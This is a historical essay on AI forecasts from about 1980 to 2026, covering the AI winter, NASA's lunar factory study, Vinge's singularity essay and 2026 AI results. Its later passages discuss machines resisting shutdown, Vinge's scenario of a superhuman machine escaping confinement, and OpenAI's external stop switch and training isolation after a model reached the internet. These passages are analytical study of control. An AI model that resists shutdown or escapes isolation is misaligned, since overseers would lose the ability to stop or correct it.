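Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He sketched a worst case for 1989, in which DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had collapsed, Japan had given up on the Fifth Generation, every start-up had failed and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought even a milder version was unlikely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

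Schank was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups, and many of their members had only read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, and company presidents to then complain to senior defence officials, who controlled much of the research money. He also admitted that ten years earlier, when a colleague warned him that he was promising too much, he had answered that he could do it all in ten years. He now thought he might not manage it in fifty.

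John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed R1, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. He said that when people considered their own work, they did not believe that "super-intelligent computer programs are right around the corner", and that he was often more optimistic than they were about what a program could do for them. This supports Muehlhauser's view, at least for business customers.

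But B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University recalled that even five years earlier, AI people "used to go around talking about" how they would clone the human mind. If he remembered correctly, some researchers still talked this way in about 1979, the year before NASA's summer study, so the NASA team's confidence may have been less unusual in 1980 than it would have been in 1984.

Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, also told the panel about the public's fears. He had just come from a seminar on AI that Isaac Asimov had organised for people from all walks of life, who worried that computers would invade their privacy, take their jobs and turn them into cogs in a machine. Waldrop used the term "Frankenstein Anxiety" for the fear of being replaced and out of work, not the fear of a machine that nobody could switch off. He urged AI researchers to take a position on such matters, as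 people expected physicists to do on arms control and chemists on toxic waste.

Nobody responded to this. The other speakers and the audience talked about funding, training, journalism and whether the conference still had room for science. They did not discuss how to control intelligent machines, although NASA had called for research on the subject two years earlier and many of the people best placed to do it were in the room.

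### How the boom ended

Ron Ohlander of DARPA told the panel that there would be a lot of failures, but enough successes to keep the money coming. DARPA had cut its research on speech recognition in the 1970s, and he put the chance of another such cut at "nil". At the end of 1987, the agency abandoned its autonomous land vehicle. It then moved its computing research towards fast numerical machines and away from reasoning programs.

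The market for expert systems collapsed too. Companies had bought programs to replace scarce experts, then found that they had to hire other experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems. At a guess of $100,000 a year each, they would have cost about $6 million, far less than the $40 million that R1 alone was saving, so DEC's programs were probably still worth having. Firms with smaller savings could not afford such a staff, particularly because the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists.

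Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, that expert systems had entered "the bust side" of the boom-and-bust cycle (Brooks, 1988). They were brittle because their rules described a small part of the world very simply and failed as soon as events went beyond it. He noted that start-ups were already writing business plans for neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. Neural networks had been fashionable once before, in the early 1960s, and researchers who had lived through that period were less impressed than the new enthusiasts.

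Brooks thought the cycle recurred because each new method worked on a few problems and people took it for the key to intelligence. He doubted that there was a single key and thought intelligence was a large collection of simpler processes that researchers would have to understand one by one over years and decades. If he was right, the sudden jump in ability that Good and Vinge expected was less likely, though Brooks did not discuss this.

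Even sceptics could exaggerate old forecasts. Brooks wrote that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would talk to neural networks in English. In 2025 he went back to the paper, by Bernard Widrow, and found that it proposed teaching a machine "with the language of men". Brooks had inferred the rest, and he admitted that he had exaggerated the paper's claims while accusing Widrow of overstatement.

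The failure of expert systems was evidence against hand-written rules. It did not bear directly on the forecasts of Moravec and Solomonoff, which relied on hardware trends and on theories not yet discovered. But as Senator points out in *Implications for AI Research*, a bust affects research funding and trends as well as commercial investment. The bust also affected what people were willing to call their work. At the 1984 panel, a businessman from a large company said that his small group was already dropping the term "AI" and talking about "knowledge systems". Researchers who continued with neural networks often called their field machine learning or pattern recognition.

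According to Communications of the ACM, English-language texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often in 2010 as at the peak in the 1980s. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### What happened to the lunar factory

NASA's plan for a self-replicating factory failed several years before the AI winter, so the winter can't explain the failure. Robert Frosch left the agency in 1981, when the presidency changed hands, and the new leadership did not fund the plan. Georg von Tiesenhausen submitted an official proposal for further work on replication and closure, but Freitas and Merkle report that nothing came of it. Charles Rosen, who had founded the robotics group at SRI, tried to interest the National Science Foundation in self-replicating robots but also got no money.

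Cost alone is a poor explanation for the plan's rejection. The summer study had cost less than $1 million, and even the team's highest estimate for the first demonstration was less than a tenth of what DARPA was about to announce for Strategic Computing. Freitas and Merkle suspect institutional resistance inside NASA. Freitas had helped write the plan, so he may have been inclined to blame the people who turned it down.

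A recollection by the engineer George Friedman suggests a simpler reason. Jim Burke, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had tried repeatedly to set up a prize for the first self-replicating machine. Friedman discussed the subject with the heads of robotics at the laboratory and at a Californian university, who told him that replication was too difficult, would take too long and was not necessary for the scientific missions they were planning. Photographing a planet, for example, does not require a probe that can copy itself. Replication is worthwhile only for a customer who wants something like a million tons of solar cells, and NASA had no such customer.

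In June 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he was still interested in self-replicating systems but knew of "no one now working seriously" on them. The following month, *Omni* published a full-length article by Freitas on self-replicating robots. The magazine's scepticism about the idea dated from early 1980, before the summer study began, so it was not a response to the team's design. Frosch later recalled that at NASA "too many other problems got in the way", and then his time there ended.

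None of these accounts mentions danger as a reason for rejecting the plan. The team had raised the safety questions as part of the factory project, so when NASA decided not to pursue it, work on those questions lost its sponsor too.

### Who took up the study's ideas

Freitas and Merkle say the study directly inspired several works, including a 1984 master's thesis at the University of Notre Dame, a legal analysis of molecular replicators, a Japanese study of a lunar factory, and a novel by James Hogan, whose earlier book the team had cited. The Japanese example looks doubtful, because the summary they quote describes robots building a lunar station by 2024, with a permanent staff of six, and has nothing about robots copying themselves.

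The clearest link between the study and later safety work is Freitas, who went on to help draft the Foresight guidelines. His role in both projects is good evidence that he carried an interest in the problem from one to the other. It is weaker evidence that the guidelines' ban on replication in nature came from the study, because the drafters also had the biologists' rules and Drexler's writings to work from.

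NASA's influence on Drexler is more doubtful. His first paper appeared before NASA's final report, so the report can't have been the source of his basic idea. His active shields resemble the team's predators, but anyone who thinks of replicators as germs could arrive at the same defence.

### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* did most to spread these concerns to later writers. He presented it in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. This time he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such things within thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years to avoid a deadline that kept moving.

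Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of hardware, but he admitted that the computing power needed to match the brain was uncertain. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would reach the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought single nerve cells might do far more computing than people supposed, in which case computers could be ten billion times too weak. Closing that gap would take 50 years at the rate Moravec usually assumed, and about 133 years at Solomonoff's. Vinge thought that in that case progress might stall before machines became intelligent.

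Vinge was more pessimistic about safety than Good. He argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, because any country or company that gave up automation would leave its advantages to a rival. He also rejected Drexler's suggestion that people could confine a superhuman machine and examine its results before using them. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Five years of planning an escape would take less than three minutes of the masters' time. The argument is strong if the machine can act on the world or persuade its guards, but thinking fast doesn't help it escape if it can do neither, so much depends on what it is allowed to send out.

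Vinge also thought that building rules into the machine would not work. The NASA team had doubted such rules because the machine might rewrite them. Vinge thought people would leave them out, because rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine less capable, and competitors would therefore prefer machines without them.

He looked for a safer route in what he called intelligence amplification, using computers to make people more intelligent. Examples were teams of people and programs at chess tournaments, and direct links between computers and the brain. But he was not sure it was safer. People have evolved to see competition as deadly, and he thought a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human.

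### Influence or resemblance?

Vinge quoted Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion at length, and his reference list includes Moravec, Minsky, Drexler, Dyson and his own *Omni* column of 1983, but not the NASA study. He may still have read the study, but his argument doesn't depend on it, and NASA's sponsorship of the symposium is not evidence of a connection.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a later history of the field, similarly traces the early ideas from Turing through Good to Vinge, and then to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People and organisations link the last of these steps. In the 1990s a fairly close group of futurists, including Yudkowsky, discussed the singularity on internet mailing lists. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the institute that later became MIRI.

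Some later ideas do resemble the NASA team's. The team thought engineers might have to give an unattended machine survival instincts. Stephen Omohundro, an American AI researcher, later argued that a machine with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if it no longer exists. He reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning, since his machine needs no built-in instinct.

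The unpluggability problem also has a modern counterpart. Burden et al. describe work by Nate Soares and colleagues on a machine that has a shutdown button and chooses whatever action it values most. If the machine places too little value on being shut down, it will resist. If it places too much value on it, it will try to make people press the button. If its designers strike a balance, it has a reason to take big risks, because shutdown protects it from the consequences of a bad result.

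The NASA team had asked which abilities a machine would need to defeat its off switch, whereas Soares and his colleagues asked what preferences it would have. Their argument contains no trace of the team's list of four abilities, though one might expect some if they had borrowed from it. Good, Hogan and Fredkin had all written about switching off a powerful machine before the NASA report appeared, so the question of how to do so was easy to reach independently.

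## How the forecasts compare with what was built by 2026

Almost every forecast from around 1980 that named a date before 2010 was wrong. The forecasts that could still come true as of December 2026, including NASA's, gave long time ranges.

### What "the next several decades" meant

If "several" means three to five decades, the NASA team expected advanced AI and self-replicating systems between 2010 and 2030. Freitas's horizon for the whole summer study also ends in 2030. The earlier dates in *Conclusions and Recommendations* and NASA's technology assessment are only for what the agency might do if funded.

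The Replicating Systems Concepts Team doesn't seem to have had a worked-out date for the factory. It suggested that NASA hire contractors to trace how automation had progressed, extend the trend, and "predict when it will be feasible" to build the factory, which probably wouldn't have been needed if the team already had a forecast it trusted. So "the next several decades" is best read as a loose guess of 2010 to 2030, a period with four years remaining as of 2026.

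| Forecast | Due | What happened | How clear the test is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: the computing power of a brain for $1 million | 1988 | Nothing on sale came close | Fairly clear, given his estimate of the brain |
| Frosch: the technology for a self-copying lunar factory | About 1990 | Nobody developed it | Clear, though NASA never funded the work |
| Japan's Fifth Generation: computers that understand speech and pictures and draw inferences | Early 1990s | The project ended without them | Clear |
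| DARPA: a vehicle that drives itself 50 km across country | Early 1990s | DARPA gave up in 1987. Driverless vehicles finished a desert course of over 200 km in 2005 | Clear |
| Jastrow: silicon begins to match the human brain | 1990s | It did not | Fairly clear, but "begins" is vague |
| NASA: an intelligent Earth-watching system | 2000 | NASA did not build the system it had planned | Poor, because the date depended on funding |
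| Freitas: household robots that climb stairs, wash dishes and obey speech | 2005 | Shops sold robot vacuum cleaners | Clear |
| NASA team: a self-replicating factory on the Moon | Early 21st century | Nobody built one | Poor, because this was a recommendation |
| Moravec: "truly smart machines" | 2010 | None existed | Fairly clear |
| Solomonoff: a machine about as good as a person in several fields | 1995–2023 | Arguable. The language models of 2023 could answer questions in many fields | Poor |
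| NASA team: advanced AI and self-replicating systems | About 2010–2030 | AI has largely arrived, but self-replicating factories have not | Poor for AI, clear for factories |
| Nilsson: machines match people, then surpass them | 2004–2034 | They surpass people at some mental work | Poor until 2034 |

The forecasts that held up did so partly because a 30-year window is hard to miss, so they are not much evidence of skill. The doubters did no better. In the 1972 survey, 42 per cent of those who gave a date for human-level machine intelligence put it after 2022, and they may be right by only a few years.

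Moravec's hardware forecast used a benchmark of a million PDP-10s. A PDP-10 ran very roughly half a million instructions a second, so a million of them would run about half a trillion. In 1983 DARPA put the fastest conventional computers at 30 to 40 million instructions a second, more than ten thousand times too slow. Moravec had expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years, but they did not.

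Moravec's ordinary trend was much more accurate. If the price fell tenfold every five years from a billion dollars in 1978, it would reach a thousand dollars in 2008. By then a graphics card costing a few hundred dollars could do about half a trillion arithmetic operations a second, although it suited a narrower range of programs than a general-purpose computer. Yet nobody had an intelligent machine in 2008. Over the next few years researchers learned to train large neural networks on such chips, and the AI models of 2026 descend from that work. Slow computers were holding AI back, as Moravec argued, but software did not keep pace with hardware as he expected.

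### Ninety-five forecasts compared

The best-known study of how well people predict AI, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used 257 predictions, made since 1950, that MIRI's contractors had gathered. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year by fixed rules. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median estimate from a group of experts. If a forecaster had predicted only a slightly weaker or a much stronger machine, he used that date unchanged.

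Of the 62 forecasts by experts, 21 (34 per cent) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the forecaster wrote, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39 per cent). Experts often differed from one another by fifty years. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed, mostly made before the AI winter, looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the life expectancy of 55 forecasters, and only 12 of them had picked a date within five years of their expected death, contrary to a popular joke that AI enthusiasts always expect the machine just in time to save them from dying.

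They had predicted that experts would forecast badly. Research on expertise shows that people learn to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone forecasting human-level AI in 1980 faced a problem with no precedent and might wait thirty years for the answer.

The study could not measure whether experts predict AI more accurately than other people, though it is often cited as showing that they do not. No human-level machine existed in 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed was wrong, whoever had made it. The study instead compared how far ahead experts and others set their dates. With groups of only 62 and 33, a gap of up to about 20 percentage points could be due to chance, so a real difference between them might not have shown up.

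Converting forecasts to single years also discards a lot of information. Minsky's "four to 400 years" would become 202 years. Under the same rule, Solomonoff's likelier range for a machine as good as a person gives 2009, or 24 years ahead, which fits the cluster. Nilsson's gives 2019, or 35 years ahead, and Moravec's date for truly smart machines was 32 years ahead. Three forecasts are too few to prove anything, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone around 1980 was saying "twenty years".

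The sample also leaves out anyone who never published a date, such as an expert who thought the question unanswerable, and editing the list later could not add these people.

### Have events since 2012 changed the lesson?

A forecast made in 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away gave dates of 2028 to 2037, which look quite reasonable in late 2026. The failure of earlier forecasts did not mean that AI would always be twenty years away.

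The forecasters of 2012 didn't necessarily know more than earlier ones. Suppose that every year since 1960 somebody had predicted human-level machine intelligence "in twenty years", and that it arrives in 2030. The fifty forecasts from 1960 to 2009 would all be too early and the one from 2010 would be exactly right, although it was based on the same reasoning. Armstrong and Sotala advised being much less certain about any date. That advice holds up well because it allows for an early arrival.

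One of their reasons has weakened, because forecasters can now compare their expectations with new AI models every few months and so get some of the feedback that people lacked in 1980. In the 2014 sequel, Armstrong and colleagues also found that explicit models did better than personal judgement. This fits Moravec's case, since his trend held and his guess about a sudden price fall did not. But they warned that it is very hard to tell in advance whom to trust. By every reasonable standard, the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth meeting should have been more reliable about AI than Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher attacking the field from outside, but Dreyfus proved more reliable.

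Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper also distinguished between two kinds of progress, and that distinction has since had an unusually direct test. Some progress comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, and people can predict it fairly well. Other progress needs an insight that nobody has had yet. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They asked how anyone could estimate when somebody would prove it.

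In *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, published in *Scientific American* on 12 August 2026, Howlett reported that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis, which was proved 100 days later.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He had found it with Claude and published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof ran to 17 million lines, probably more Lean than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians checked it with several programs and confirmed that every step was valid. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York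 University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had published in September.

In 1982, *Artificial Intelligence* called machines' inability to form and test hypotheses the major gap in the field. AI has since closed that gap in mathematics, where it can find long proofs by proposing many intermediate claims, trying them and abandoning those that fail. This was easier in mathematics because the proof checker Lean rejects a bad step at once, whereas a biologist may wait months for an experiment and then disagree with colleagues about the result.

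The same limit applies when the proof is used as evidence about programming. Seventeen million lines of working code is a very large amount, but a proof has an exact specification, which most software lacks. Most software therefore remains open to Brian Smith's 1985 objection that people may have specified the wrong thing.

Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The result therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can do when it has to choose its own problems.

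The result was also hard to explain. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the day after the release, that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A Lean version of only 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). That is over 200 times shorter, but still too long for a mathematician to take in over a weekend. In 1984, Michie and Johnston had worried about machines whose answers were correct but incomprehensible, using a chess endgame as their example. The worry is milder here because anyone can run the checker.

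People around 1980 mostly imagined a machine that would reach human ability in every area at about the same time. AI in 2026 is instead far ahead of nearly everyone at some mathematics but struggles to write up the results. This unevenness is the main reason the later rows of the table are so hard to judge. The NASA team's guess looks right by the loose standard of "advanced AI", but even spectacular success in one field can't show whether it was right by the stricter standard of human-level machine intelligence, which covers roughly the whole range of intellectual work.

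### How far self-replicating machines have come

Nobody has built a machine that makes a working copy of itself from raw materials. The nearest things are living organisms and whole economies. The NASA team remarked that industrial societies were already very large replicating systems made of people and machines. NASA's *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) predicted that, if automation continued in the same direction, a country's entire industry would "soon" run with little human labour and so amount to a self-replicating system. By 2026, no country was near that.

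Engineers have reproduced parts of the process:

| Starting point | What engineers have done | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made modules | Built robots from programmable units that can assemble a copy (2003 and 2005) | Every module, in a specially prepared setting |
| A few standard parts | Designed a system with just 13 kinds of part, for structure, bending, electronics and movement (2017) | The parts |
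| Plastic | Built desktop 3D printers, such as the British RepRap of 2008, that print many of their own components | Motors, electronics, metal rods and assembly |
| Lunar soil | Partly demonstrated how to separate it into useful materials | Nearly everything else |

The robots in the top row correspond to the first phase of NASA's plan, in which a robot builds a copy of itself from supplied parts. *More Recent Developments* describes them as descendants of the simple self-copying blocks of the 1950s and says they still need a great deal of work before they could evolve significantly. The number of kinds of part, 13, is close to the dozen or so that von Neumann chose for his imaginary machine in a sea of spare parts.

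RepRap provides the closest thing to a figure for closure. It can print around half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. That is less than half the job, because the remaining parts include the motors and the chips, and chips are made in some of the most complex factories in the world.

The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had a more useful measure of a machine's independence. In a 1967 article on self-reproducing machines, he used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything such a machine needs from outside, including energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. The more complicated the frame, the less independent the machine. By this measure RepRap is hardly independent, because its frame includes most of modern industry. Zuse started to build an assembly machine as a first step towards a self-reproducing one, but abandoned it in 1974.

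Electronics are the hardest parts for a self-replicating factory to make on the Moon. Freitas and Merkle describe a study by the roboticist Gregory Chirikjian, whose robots would use relays and vacuum tubes because a lunar factory could make these far more easily than chips. His group built demonstration circuits from transistors set in LEGO blocks. Relays could steer a digging machine, but they could not replace the computer in NASA's design, which needed 272 billion bits of memory. If each bit needed a one-gram relay, the memory alone would weigh 272,000 tons, while the whole seed factory was supposed to weigh 100 tons.

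Alex Ellery regards the motor as the key obstacle to his own lunar machine, so he has concentrated on printing motors from lunar materials. He has also outlined ways of making sensors and simple electronics. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery (2016) compared the benefits of self-replication with those of cheaper rockets. Skylon, a proposed British spaceplane that was never built, was expected to cut the cost of reaching orbit by about 90 per cent. The gain from replication would be far larger, as at Woods Hole, but it depends on having a working machine, which nobody has built.

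Like the NASA team in 1980, Ellery found no fundamental obstacle to a self-replicating machine. In a 2020 paper, he was still arguing for such a machine and looking to the origin of life for its essential features. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* summarises the paper.

Other planners no longer require replication from the start. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed sending simple machines to the Moon that would be operated from Earth and could make only some of their own parts. Each generation would build a better one. According to a passage quoted in Fabbaloo's *3D printing the key to the solar system* (2016), the machinery would advance from roughly that of the 1700s to that of the present in "just a few decades". Such a system might never copy itself exactly, because by the time it could, it would be making something more advanced.

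This is a more sensible plan than a finished 100-ton seed, since it can be useful long before it reaches closure. But its result is scheduled for about as long after 2013 as the NASA team's was after 1980. Dave Dietzler's *Making It on the Moon* appeared in the journal of NSS, an American society that promotes space settlement. It also starts from a lunar "industrial seed" that expands with local materials. One of the seed's intended products is material for solar power satellites, the market the Woods Hole group had in mind.

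The NASA team was wrong to treat advanced AI and self-replicating machines as equally close. AI researchers could improve a program thousands of times on the same computers, and businesses paid for the results at every stage. A lunar factory that made 80 per cent of its own parts would still need rockets to deliver the rest, and such a factory has no customers yet.

Software offers a better test of the team's ideas about machine sociobiology. In 1991 the ecologist Tom Ray published Tierra, a system in which small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. Faster copiers spread, as the team would have expected. Short parasitic programs that nobody had designed also appeared. They could not reproduce alone, so they used their neighbours' code. This supports the team's prediction that cheating can evolve among machines that don't intend to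 cheat. But *More Recent Developments* also reports that every artificial system of this sort so far has settled down after an initial burst of novelty, which is some evidence against the more elaborate societies of friends and deceivers that the team imagined.

### How a company stops its models

The NASA team asked whether a switch inside a machine could be made secure against that machine. In 2026 OpenAI relies mainly on switches outside the machine. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job at the company that runs a model. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, output also stops.

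That last feature is the reversed arrangement from the televised robot fights. A false stop would have been a serious setback on the Moon, but in a data centre it only wastes some computing time, so the designers can accept it.

An external switch also avoids the problem that most worried the NASA team. A model cannot remove the switch by rewriting its own program, because the switch is not part of that program. To avoid being stopped, it would have to interfere with the computers that run Control Room or copy itself to a machine elsewhere, so isolation is as important as the switch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds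 that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the network.

OpenAI had a practical reason for these measures. A research model had gained limited internet access, and the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

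The 35 seconds begin when a person or monitoring program decides to stop the model. At Xerox, the worm had all night to spread before anyone noticed it, and the stop message then worked at once. Detection is likely to be the slow part for OpenAI as well. A large group of models can still do a lot in 35 seconds. If 10,000 copies each write 100 words a second, they produce 35 million words before they stop.

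Someone also has to be willing to stop development. In its written policy, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" if a model becomes able, among other things, to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. Development could resume only once the company had specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported outside experts' view that OpenAI might already have crossed one of its own red lines. Fortune notes that the policy is a voluntary commitment, although European law now requires leading AI developers to have some kind of policy like it. A company that sets the threshold, tests its own models against it and loses money by stopping has an incentive to conclude that they haven't reached it.

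Control Room covers only OpenAI's own research computers. If someone stole a model and ran it elsewhere, the company would have no way to switch it off.
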